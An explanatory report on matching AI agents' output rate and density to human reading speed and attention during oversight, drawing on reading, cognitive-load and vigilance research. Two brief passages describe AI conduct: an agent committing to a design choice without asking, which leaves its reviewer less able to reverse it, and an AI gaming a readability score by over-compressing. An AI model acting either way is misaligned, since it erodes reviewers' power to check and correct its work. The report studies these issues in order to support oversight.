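# Pacing AI Communication to Human Reading and Comprehension During Oversight

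## What is pacing, and why would an AI system need it?

Pacing, in AI oversight, means adjusting when, how fast and in what form an AI system's output reaches the person who checks it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write much faster than people read. Many also work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, with little human involvement between steps. Organisations that use agents often still want a person to check what the agents did. How well that person can check it depends partly on how much material arrives and how quickly, and a designer can change both.

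Human oversight means that people watch over an AI system and can intervene. A reviewer checks the system's output or actions and can stop or change them. For example, a reviewer may be a programmer who reads the code an agent wrote, or an accounts clerk who approves the payments it proposes. Rate is how many words, items or requests reach the reviewer per unit of time. Density is how much the reviewer must understand per word or per screen. A travel itinerary and a change to a hospital's drug-dosing rules may both be 300 words long, but the dosing change takes far longer to check.

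Review capacity is the amount of output a reviewer can check properly in a given time. It falls as text gets denser, so a figure in words per hour applies only to a particular kind of text. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time and power to notice a fault and change the outcome, so clicking "approve" on a page without time to read it does not count.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions, all of which an effective overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in ways that matter. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation, including the system's state, the available interventions and their likely consequences. Self-control, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains it, involves acting autonomously and staying attentive. The overseer also needs fitting intentions,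 because someone unwilling to make the effort to reduce a risk is not an effective overseer, however much power they have. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave these definitions open to interpretation, and access that is enough in one setting may fall short in another.

A high rate threatens at least three of the four conditions. Text that arrives faster than the reviewer can read it reduces epistemic access. If the agent has already acted by the time the reviewer reaches the relevant line, the reviewer has also lost most or all causal power. A long stream of material also wears down attention, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* suggests that self-control may often come before the other two, because a reviewer whose attention has lapsed soon stops knowing what is going on. The effect of rate on intentions is less obvious, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight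 of AI* proposes that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, and an endless queue is probably neither motivating nor satisfying.

### When the reviewer looks

A reviewer can read an AI system's output as it appears, approve its actions one by one, or check its finished work. The system's speed causes a different problem in each case.

Most chatbot users read along as the text streams onto the screen a few words at a time, and they can interrupt. The relevant rate is words per minute. Xiao and Yang (2025) point out in *Streaming, Fast and Slow* that the available computing power usually sets this rate, so a hard argument may stream as quickly as a simple recipe. A reader who falls behind can scroll back, but is then no longer watching what the system is currently doing.

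With one-by-one approval, the agent stops before an action such as deleting a file or sending an email and waits for a yes or no. The rate here is the number of approval requests per hour. The agent can't take these actions until the reviewer approves them, which protects the reviewer's causal power. But each request interrupts the work, and the reviewer may have to decide on a single step without seeing where it leads.

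A reviewer who checks finished work can choose when to start and how fast to read. The rate is measured in items per day, and a backlog shows that it is too high. The review may also come too late. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses an architectural dependency, a component that other parts of a program will rely on, then writes those parts and their tests without asking anyone. A developer who later disagrees with the choice has all the information but much less practical power to act on it, because reversing the choice means redoing much of what the agent built on it. If the developer steps in too early, however, there may not yet be enough work to judge.

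Reichel and colleagues therefore distinguish speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is distributed over time. Two agents might each finish a program in a day, one working without a break and the other working faster but pausing for an hour before it commits to a database design. Their speed over the day is the same, but only the second agent gives a reviewer a chance to review the design while it is still easy to change. Reichel and colleagues call creating such chances on purpose "deliberate pacing". It can mean pausing the agent, postponing later work until a person has reviewed the earlier work, or changing when intermediate results go to the reviewer. They do not recommend slowness for its own sake, and they accept that monitoring the work as it happens, or reviewing it afterwards, will sometimes be enough without any delay.

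The paper is a proposal based on a review of 20 sources about slowing down in software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. It proposes future research to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions and retrospective review. It also explains well why the problem is more acute now. Most of the older sources were written on the assumption that developers write their own code and think about it as they do. When an agent writes the code, it can add a feature or rebuild a module quickly, but a person still takes as long as before to judge whether the feature was worth adding.

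### How fast models write, and how fast people read

Language models produce text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Xiao and Yang put the average speed of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, at about 60 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 2,700 words per minute (wpm). Adults typically read at 238 wpm, so a person needs more than 11 minutes to read one minute of the model's output.

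Xiao and Yang regard this surplus mainly as a waste of computing power that a service could use for other users. In their model of chat, text that arrives too fast does the reader no harm. That seems right for someone who asks for an explanation of inflation, since the words stay on the screen and nothing happens until the reader is ready. But it fails when an agent acts on the text before the reviewer has finished reading. The paper does not cover code generation or communication between agents, where this difference would matter most.

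Not all newer models write faster than GPT-4o did. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at up to 54 tokens a second, slightly below GPT-4o's speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026, at 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on the setting. Its November 2026 successor writes 103 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced a very large model that passes 1,000 tokens a second, which the company offered for a two-week trial at three times the usual price. The table converts these speeds at the same ratio of about three-quarters of a word per token, which varies with the model and the kind of text.

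| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of 238 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 2,700 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 54 | 2,430 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 69 | 3,105 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 103 | 4,635 | 19 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | 1,000 | 45,000 | 189 |

Customers can pay double the price per token for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). With the full speedup, a model that normally generates 103 tokens a second would produce roughly 11,600 wpm, or 49 times the reading rate.

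These multiples apply only while a model is writing its answer, so they exaggerate the problem for a single agent. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 232 seconds before Claude Fable 5.2, at its max setting, produced the first token of an answer. The model spends that time working through the problem in intermediate text called reasoning. A report of 1,200 words, or 1,600 tokens, then takes about 16 seconds to write and arrives after a little over four minutes in total. A person needs five minutes to read it, so the agent is only about 20 per cent faster than its reader over the whole cycle. The model averages 44 minutes per task on the firm's main benchmark, so a reviewer who read one such report per task would be idle most of the time.

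How far a model outpaces its reader depends on its effort setting, though, and on what the reviewer has to read. At its lowest effort, Claude Fable 5.1 begins to answer after 2.27 seconds and writes 55 tokens a second, so it could write nearly ten such reports in the time it takes a person to read one. If Claude Fable 5.2 writes its reasoning at the same 103 tokens a second throughout the 232-second wait, it produces about 18,000 words before the report starts, and those would take an hour and a quarter to read.

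Several agents running at once can produce reports faster than one person can read them, even if each agent is slow. Nine agents that each need 44 minutes per task, with staggered starts, produce a report every 4.9 minutes, slightly less time than one person needs to read 1,200 words. With twenty agents, the gap between reports shrinks to 2.2 minutes. If the agents stream text for somebody to read along, five streams at GPT-4o's speed add up to 13,500 wpm, 57 times the reading rate. An operator can add agents in minutes, but each reviewer reads one text at a time. For long tasks, the number of agents therefore probably matters more to a reviewer than how quickly each one writes.

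### Throttling, summarization and prioritization

A designer can fit the output to the reviewer by changing how much arrives, what form it takes, or which parts the reviewer sees.

Throttling limits how much an AI produces or shows, or makes it wait, until the reviewer has caught up. For example, a chat window might release text at reading speed, or an agent might stop after every ten reports until somebody has dealt with them.

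Summarization replaces the full output with a shorter account, usually written by a language model. The reviewer of a 1,200-word report might instead see a 150-word paragraph with a link to the original. The summary tends to be denser than the full report.

Prioritization ranks or filters the output so that the reviewer sees only part of it, starting with the most important. A second AI system might score every report for risk and pass the 40 highest-scoring ones to the reviewer. The reviewer reads those in full, and the rest go through unread.

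### Two hundred reports a day

A single example lets us compare these methods on equal terms. In it, agents write 200 reports a day, each 1,200 words long. Four of them contain a serious fault that a person would want to catch before anybody acted on the report. One reviewer has four hours a day to check the reports. This volume is plausible, since seven agents running day and night could produce it at 44 minutes a report.

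The day's output comes to 240,000 words. At 238 words per minute, reading all of it would take 16.8 hours, and the reviewer has four. In that time the reviewer can read 57,120 words, which is 47 complete reports and part of another. The other 152 reports go unread.

A reviewer can read a faulty report and still miss the fault, so the example assumes that a reviewer who reads one in full catches the fault 70% of the time. This figure is illustrative and does not come from a study. The true rate would vary with the subject, the kind of fault and the person. Assuming perfect detection would overstate the benefit of every method that puts more reports in front of the reviewer. At a 70% detection rate, even a reviewer with unlimited time would catch an average of 2.8 of the four faults.

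With only four hours and no indication of which reports are faulty, the reviewer might pick 47 at random. On average, those include 0.94 of the day's four faulty reports and the reviewer catches 0.66 faulty reports, so more than three serious faults a day get past. On nearly half of days, the reviewer catches nothing and cannot tell whether that is because the reports were sound.

Some of the other assumptions overstate how much a reviewer can get through. The assumed reviewer never looks up a source, writes down an objection or takes a break, works as well in the fourth hour as in the first, and needs no more time to check a report than to read it. Even then, finishing all 200 reports in the four hours would require reading at 1,000 wpm, a little over four times the ordinary rate.

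## How fast can people read and still understand?

The reviewer in the example gets through 47 reports a day at the average reading rate of 238 words per minute. Reading faster would raise that number without extra staff or changes to the agents. How much the reviewer would miss depends on why they are reading. They can read much faster than 238 wpm and lose fairly little if they only want the gist of a report, but probably not if they are looking for a mistake.

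### How the eyes move through a text

A reader's eyes stop several times a second and jump between stops. The stops, called fixations, last around 200 to 250 milliseconds, and the reader takes in a few letters during each one. Most of the jumps, called saccades, go forward, and they often skip short or predictable words. Some go back to an earlier word or line, usually because the reader misread something or can't make a sentence fit with what came before.

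*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes the reading researcher Seidenberg's rough calculation of how fast people can read. A reader sees about seven letters clearly in each fixation and makes about four fixations a second, or 240 a minute, which comes to about 1,680 letters a minute. An average word takes up six characters, including the space after it, so the reader covers about 280 words a minute.

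The 280 wpm ceiling is only approximate. Seidenberg's ranges go up to eight letters per fixation and five fixations a second, which would give 400 wpm, and neither speed allows for rereading. When Brysbaert asked 48 keen readers to time themselves on the next book they had planned to read, 11 averaged more than 300 wpm.

### Who reads at 238 words per minute?

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute (wpm), according to Brysbaert's meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The estimate for fiction is 260 wpm, mainly because novels use shorter words. Psychologists had long quoted 300 wpm as the normal rate, based partly on very short tests and unusually able students.

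Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 wpm. In the example, a reviewer reading at 175 wpm would finish 35 reports in four hours, and one reading at 300 wpm would finish 60. Brysbaert found little evidence that people who naturally read faster understand less, so the faster reviewer isn't necessarily more careless.

The participants were mostly university students, so the average may be too high for other groups. In one of the studies, students read at 248 wpm and people from the wider community at 218 wpm. Reading also slows with age, though healthy adults don't seem to slow down much before 60 or 65. People reading in a second language are slower at any age. Fairly proficient Dutch speakers who read half a novel in each language were 17% slower in English, which would bring the day's 47 reports down to about 39. Less proficient readers slow down far more. Japanese university students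 who had studied English for six years at school read easy passages at 139 wpm if they could answer most of the questions afterwards, and at 61 wpm if they couldn't.

People also read faster when somebody is watching. Brysbaert describes a study where students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory and 69 minutes to read it at home, with no difference in their quiz scores. The home readers timed themselves and took the quiz later, so the two times are not strictly comparable. But a reviewer at a desk with email open probably reads more like the students at home.

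Harder text slows everybody down, and Brysbaert offers a simple correction for it:

expected rate = 238 × 4.6 ÷ average word length in letters

The 4.6 in the formula is the average word length, in letters, of English non-fiction. Brysbaert's paper averages 5.1 letters a word, which gives an expected rate of 215 wpm. For passages in an older experiment that averaged 5.4 letters, the formula predicts 203 wpm, but participants read at only 182. Brysbaert uses word length as a stand-in for difficulty because difficult texts tend to contain long words. The formula will therefore overestimate reading speed for a text that is hard for some other reason, such as a change to a hospital's dosing rules, which may consist almost entirely of short words and numbers.

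### Carver's five reading speeds

The psychologist Carver thought that people have five reading speeds and switch between them depending on why they are reading. The table applies these speeds to the example.

| Purpose | Words per minute | Minutes per 1,200-word report | Reports in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing a text | 138 | 8.7 | 27 |
| Learning it for a multiple-choice test | 200 | 6.0 | 40 |
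| Ordinary reading | 300 | 4.0 | 60 |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 2.7 | 90 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 1.8 | 130 |

Even a reviewer who did nothing but scan for particular words would leave 70 of the 200 reports untouched.

Carver based the middle figure partly on an experiment in which people read 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 wpm. They understood less of each passage as the speed went up, but the amount they understood per minute kept rising until about 300 wpm and then fell. So a reader who wants to take in as much as possible from a large pile should accept some loss on each page. This suits a student with a long reading list better than a reviewer looking for four faulty reports, which could be anywhere in the pile and could be missed at that speed.

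Brysbaert doubts that most of these gears exist. If people had one gear at 200 wpm and another at 300, the speeds of the 48 book readers should have clustered around two values, but they formed a single cluster around 260 wpm. People slow to perhaps 100 wpm when they have to recall a text afterwards, but eye-tracking studies suggest that they read forward at much the same speed and then spend the extra time rereading.

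It seems to matter which parts of a text readers go back to. In one study that Brysbaert reviews, almost half the participants read straight through at 231 wpm, and their summaries of the text scored 77%. About a quarter also read straight through, but at 133 wpm, and scored 66%. Another group took about as long as these slow readers but returned to the places where a new topic began, and scored 83%. The slow group may simply have contained weaker readers, but the result is still a reason not to judge a review by how long the page was open.

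Brysbaert regards only the distinction between reading and scanning as well supported. People who scan for a word make longer eye jumps and shorter stops, and they hardly slow down for unfamiliar words, which suggests they check each word's shape without working out its meaning. Skimmers may mix the two, scanning or skipping until something looks interesting and then reading normally for a while, but Brysbaert says nobody has properly tested this idea. If it is right, a skimmer's chance of catching a fault depends heavily on whether the passage containing it looked interesting.

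### What readers lose when they speed up

In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 28 fourth-year medical students as they read five-line patient descriptions. The students read at 202 words per minute when told to read carefully and 471 words per minute when told to skim for the gist.

Reduced rereading accounted for 88% of the time saved. The time the students spent going back over a description fell by three quarters, from 12.4 to 3.0 seconds, while the time they spent on their first pass fell by less than a quarter, from 5.5 to 4.3 seconds. Soltan and colleagues asked harder questions after careful reading than after skimming, so they did not measure how much the students understood.

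*The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* (Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022) measured how skimming affects reading speed and comprehension. Its 32 participants each read 20 short Wikipedia passages for comprehension, then skimmed 20 more. Skimming roughly halved the time spent on each sentence, while the share of correct answers fell only from 91% to 86%.

These scores make skimming look a little better than it was, because the questions had yes-or-no answers and a person who understood nothing would still get half of them right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew 82% of the answers after reading and 72% after skimming. Everyone also skimmed second, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

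The loss can be much larger under a hard time limit. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, gave 39 people 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. They answered 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly with 90 seconds, but only 59% with 30 seconds. Yet their reading speed rose only from 166 to 191 wpm. They adapted mostly by skipping more words and going back much less often. At 191 wpm a person covers about 95 words in 30 seconds, so some of the loss may come from text they never reached.

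However, *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* (Miyata, Minagawa-Kawai et al., 2012) cites an experiment by Walczyk and colleagues in which mild time pressure improved comprehension. Participants had to read slightly faster than they normally would, and the suggested explanation is that the limit made them try harder. This fits with the students who took twice as long at home as in the laboratory and learned no more. A mild deadline might reduce the time a bored reviewer loses to distraction. This evidence only weakly supports a harsh deadline, and it doesn't support the 1,000 wpm that the reviewer would need to finish all 200 reports.

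### Speed reading and word-by-word display

For decades, courses and apps have promised to teach speed reading. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research behind them and found that readers trade speed for accuracy. According to Brysbaert's summary of the review, nobody can read at more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding.

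Miyata and colleagues tested three people who had trained for six to eight years in a Japanese speed-reading method. They read short novels faster than 14 untrained readers but understood less. In a second study, a more advanced expert did better, reading faster than the untrained group with a comprehension score that was lower, but not significantly. We can't conclude from one person that others could learn to do the same.

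Some apps flash words one after another in the same spot so that the eyes don't have to move. If eye movements limit reading speed, as Seidenberg's calculation suggests, this should help a lot, and over short stretches it does. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, six of nine people could follow paragraphs of about 100 words at 1,652 wpm and still answer most questions about them. But when other researchers had people read a chapter by Orwell this way for more than 20 minutes, with a button to pause the text, the readers averaged only 200 wpm and understood less than people who read the chapter in a book.

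In *A Lingering Question Addressed*, Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) played people recordings at different speeds and had them read matching texts silently. Comprehension of the recordings held up at 270 words per minute (wpm) but dropped steeply at 315. The participants' natural reading speed was 269 wpm. People seem able to turn words into meaning only so fast, whether they read or listen, so reading reports aloud to a reviewer at high speed would not get round this limit.

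Word-by-word display also makes it hard to reread. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) mention an experiment in which comprehension fell when each word was masked after the reader passed it. An AI chat window at least lets the reader scroll back.

### Reading to find a mistake

Comprehension questions test whether a reader took in what a text says. A reviewer also has to notice when what it says is wrong.

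In a related experiment, Soltan and colleagues showed 20 medical students single statements, some true and some false, such as a claim that type 2 diabetes causes bruising around the eyes. On first reading, the students spent about the same time on true and false statements. Careful readers then spent 2.1 seconds rereading false statements and 1.7 seconds rereading true ones. Skimmers spent about half a second rereading either kind, and the small difference between true and false statements was not statistically significant.

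The students reacted to false statements while rereading, which skimmers mostly don't do. Soltan and colleagues conclude that skimmers did little to connect the text with their medical knowledge. The evidence is indirect because nobody asked the students to identify the false statements. A larger experiment might also find a small effect in skimmers.

Skimmers may also overlook plain text more than highlighted text. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, a sign that they are processing what the words mean. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* (Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues, 2020) found that when people skimmed, this difference disappeared for ordinary black words but remained for blue words that looked like links. If the same applies to AI reports, a hurried reviewer will depend on the person or system that chose which words to highlight.

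Looking for errors takes longer than ordinary reading. Strukelj and Niehorster gave 60 Swedish speakers one-page texts and asked them to read normally, read thoroughly, skim or check the spelling. Their estimates imply that thorough reading took about 32% longer than normal reading and spell checking about 29% longer. At a normal reading speed of 238 wpm, that would mean roughly 180 wpm for thorough reading and 185 wpm for spell checking.

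Thorough readers and people checking for spelling mistakes both read more slowly than normal readers, but only the thorough readers scored higher on questions about the text. The spelling checkers scored lower than normal readers, by about as much as skimmers did, despite spending far longer on the page. A reviewer who goes through a report for formatting errors or missing citations may therefore judge poorly whether its argument holds. The texts contained no spelling mistakes, so the experiment didn't measure how many the checkers would have caught.

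Brysbaert's average does not show how fast people can look for errors, because the meta-analysis left out studies of proofreading. The paper does describe some old reading tests that come fairly close to proofreading. In each test, students read short paragraphs and marked the one word near the end of each that spoiled the sense. University students worked at 309 wpm on paragraphs easy enough for 11- or 12-year-olds. On the harder Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students managed 154 wpm in 1928 and 130 wpm in 1978. These students knew that every paragraph contained exactly one fault and roughly where to look, whereas the reviewer in the example knows neither, and only one report in 50 is faulty.

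Skimming would catch more faults than full reading only if the reviewer noticed more than about 35% of the faults in the skimmed reports. At 471 wpm, a reviewer can skim 94 reports in four hours, and on average these include 1.88 of the day's four faulty ones. Reading 47 reports in full catches an average of 0.66. The comprehension scores of 0.86 and 0.91 suggest that skimmers could easily exceed 35%, but the results on rereading cast doubt on this. None of these experiments measured how many faults skimmers caught.

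### Technical text, code and logs

Reading speeds for technical prose vary widely with what the reader has to do. Brysbaert cites students who read passages from a biology textbook at 171 words per minute, and others who studied chapters on physiology and how drugs move through the body at 39 words per minute. The second group worked at home and wanted to remember the material. A reviewer may not need to remember it, but one who has to understand every step of a technical argument could still read much more slowly than 171 words per minute.

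The 238 wpm figure comes from continuous prose and should not be applied to source code or server logs, where words are a poor unit. To check one line of code, a programmer may have to follow a variable through several other files, while somebody reading a log may skip hundreds of nearly identical lines to find the one that matters. An organisation that needs a rate for code or logs would do better to time its own reviewers on a sample.

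### How long does a review take?

So far the example has counted only reading time. A reviewer may also need to repeat a calculation or run a test before deciding what to do. A simple estimate of the total is:

T = W ÷ r + V + D

Here T is the review time in minutes, W the number of words, r the reading rate in words per minute, V the time needed to verify what the text says, and D the time needed to decide. The rate should fit the reader, the text and the purpose, so 238 words per minute is a starting point for a native speaker reading ordinary prose.

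If the words in the 1,200-word reports average 5.1 letters, the reviewer reads at 215 wpm and takes 5.6 minutes to read each report. If the reviewer also spends three minutes checking claims and one minute deciding, each report takes 9.6 minutes, and the reviewer finishes 25 in four hours. Someone who only read the reports, at the standard rate, would finish 47. The checking and deciding times are illustrative and would vary a great deal between jobs.

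Checking has to catch enough extra faults to make up for the reports the reviewer no longer has time to read. On average, 25 reports contain half a faulty one, so even a reviewer who checked them and caught every fault would catch fewer than the 0.66 a day caught by reading 47 reports without checking. This comparison assumes that reading alone reveals 70% of the faults. That may be true for contradictions and bad reasoning, but a plausible invented sales figure looks the same as a real one however carefully somebody reads it. For faults like that, the three minutes of checking make the review worth doing.

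The formula also shows that reading faster helps little once checking takes up much of the time. Doubling the rate from 215 to 430 wpm, with no loss of understanding, would shorten the 9.6-minute review by 29%. The effect is smaller still for a request to approve a single action. A 30-word request takes less than eight seconds to read at the average rate, while checking that the agent is about to delete the right folder could easily take a minute. Cutting the request to 15 words would save about four seconds.

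## What limits a reviewer besides reading speed?

Even a reviewer with time to read every word will miss some faults. Spotting a fault may require remembering a figure from two pages earlier, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Their attention also fades during a long session. And when almost everything they read is fine, they become less inclined to flag anything as wrong.

### Holding several things in mind

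Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the first half of a sum while they work out the second. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, put its limit at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse. A chunk may be a single digit or a whole familiar idea, depending on what the person already knows.

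Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. The psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some lessons overwhelm students. Much of the theory depends on how many elements a person has to consider at once. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, compare learning the symbols of the chemical elements with solving an equation. A student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine, so learning the full list takes a long time but puts little load on working memory at any moment. To understand why a/b = c becomes a = cb, a beginner has to relate every step to the others. Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements in that short solution. They count one for somebody fluent in algebra, because that person recalls the whole procedure from long-term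 memory.

Comparing 30 expense claims with their receipts is tedious, but the reviewer can forget each claim before starting the next. A five-line change to the rule for approving expenses may be harder to check, since each line can alter what the others do, so the reviewer has to consider them together.

The theory traditionally divides cognitive load into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, given what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. For one geometry problem, Chen and colleagues estimate that students deal with eight elements if the solution is beside the diagram and two if the steps are written on it. Most of the extra effort goes into finding the angles the solution refers to. A reviewer has to do a similar search when an AI report gives a sales figure on the first page and its source in an appendix. Germane load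 is the effort of learning, which for a reviewer might mean working out what mistakes a particular agent tends to make.

Critics of cognitive load theory object that nobody can measure the three parts of load separately. Researchers often ask people to rate their mental effort, which gives only a total. Without separate measurements, the theory is hard to disprove. A researcher can say that a simpler lesson reduced extraneous load if it helps students, and that it reduced germane load if it hurts them.

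Sweller and colleagues responded by trying to count the load in advance. In *Element Interactivity and Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, Sweller (2010) proposed that interacting elements explain extraneous load as well as intrinsic load, so both could be measured in the same unit. Newer accounts tend to treat germane load as the working memory a learner devotes to the material, so only intrinsic and extraneous load need to be added. Chen and colleagues accept that their counts are estimates, because nobody can measure exactly what a person already knows, and they rely only on very large differences between counts.

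Most of their examples come from mathematics, and the method seems less reliable for prose. They count at least 16 interacting elements in a passage about a rare genetic syndrome. But a reader can learn that the syndrome affects movement without knowing that it affects speech, so parts of the passage seem more like the list of chemical symbols than the equation. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing between two layouts of a report than for calculating how many reports a person can handle.

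### One message at three densities

Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a backup. A padded request might read:

> The agent reviewed the available backups and found that it could free up disk space by deleting the one from March. The more recent April backup would remain, but it doesn't include the customer invoices, so deleting the March backup would leave no copy of them.

A clear version needs fewer than half the words:

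> The agent proposes deleting the March backup to free up disk space. The April backup is newer, but it leaves out the customer invoices. If the agent deletes the March backup, no copy of the invoices will remain.

An over-compressed version is shorter still:

> Delete March backup for space. Keep April (no invoices).

The padded and clear versions contain the same facts, but in the padded one the reviewer has to pick them out from phrases that add nothing. The compressed version leaves out the most important fact, that the invoices would be gone. A reviewer could work this out, but only after deciding whether "no invoices" means that the April backup lacks them or that the agent plans to remove them from it. Opening the backup to find out would take far longer than the seven or eight seconds the reviewer saved by not reading the clear version.

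Readability formulas can't detect this problem. The Gunning Fog index, which the American businessman Robert Gunning published in 1952, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

A complex word is any word, other than a name, with three or more syllables, not counting syllables added by endings such as -ed, -es and -ing. The padded version has 90 words in three sentences, and nine of the words are complex, including "commitment" and "customer". That is an average of 30 words per sentence, with 10% of the words complex, so its score is 0.4 × (30 + 10), or 16, about the level of a final-year university student.

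| Version | Words | Seconds to read at 238 wpm | Gunning Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 90 | 23 | 16.0 |
| Clear | 39 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Over-compressed | 9 | 2 | 1.8 |

By this measure, a child of seven could follow the over-compressed request. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. The clear version would get the same score if its sentences were in reverse order, or if it misstated what the April backup contains. The formula also doesn't account for how much the reader knows about backups. An organisation could use it to catch padding, but an AI system that tried to minimise its Fog score might learn to write like the third version.

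### How attention fades

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators looking for German submarines missed more and more signals as their shifts went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes his experiment. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank dial, and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

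In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, participants' detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. A half-hour break restored it to its original level. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, at least half of it in the first 15.

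These experiments apply best to somebody watching an agent work live. Mackworth's skipped step was gone in a second, whereas a mistake in a finished report stays on the page. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) cites a 1971 book in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not fall over time if the signals remain visible. People who read reports for four hours may still get tired or careless, but we can't estimate how much from Mackworth's figures.

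In live monitoring, the rate of events seems to matter a great deal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when more events occur each minute, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals, probably because they can no longer rest between events. So a reviewer would probably monitor an agent better if it logged five actions a minute rather than 30, and better still if the entries arrived at regular intervals.

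It is less clear whether performance declines over time with more complicated displays. When one researcher had people watch three displays at once, their performance began to fall almost immediately. Others used six to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout. An agent's log is more complicated than a clock hand, so a reviewer watching a log might miss many problems from the start without getting much worse over time.

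### Do people stop seeing the signals, or stop reporting them?

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1960s about what changes during a long watch. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. One is that people lose sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal. The other is that they raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they report one. Researchers usually calculate the two as follows:

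sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of signals that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals they flag. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who flags 84% of faulty reports and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If the reviewer raises c to 0.5, hits drop to 69% and false alarms to 7%, but d′ stays at 2. The reviewer can still tell faulty reports from sound ones as well as before, but lets more faulty ones through.

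Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about whether people lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion, and later evidence has not settled the question. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses might be an illusion. If people already make almost no false alarms, that rate can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. They had people watch for names of four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in names of other creatures to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the targets and these lures, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared.

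Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact exists, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that could detect such lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

What an employer should do depends on the explanation. A reviewer who has become too strict about what counts as a fault might improve if managers asked them to report every doubt, however small. A reviewer who has stopped looking needs a break or a change of task. Asking people to pay attention does little, since Klein and Feltmate report that it had no effect on Mackworth's participants.

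### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Unlike Mackworth's pointer, the pictures stayed in view, so this result seems more relevant to people who check finished work.

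In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion for reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted their criterion no less than novices did. Most of the studies set the share of targets between 2% and 5%, which includes the example reviewer's rate of four faulty reports in 200.

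The average shift may be smaller than these studies suggest. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues were also able to get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

Feedback after every picture made the shift larger. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI reports seldom learn whether a report they approved was sound, so the effect may be weaker for them. But some sorting experiments suggest that people without feedback can shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets. A reviewer who hasn't seen a serious fault for a week might begin to flag clumsy wording.

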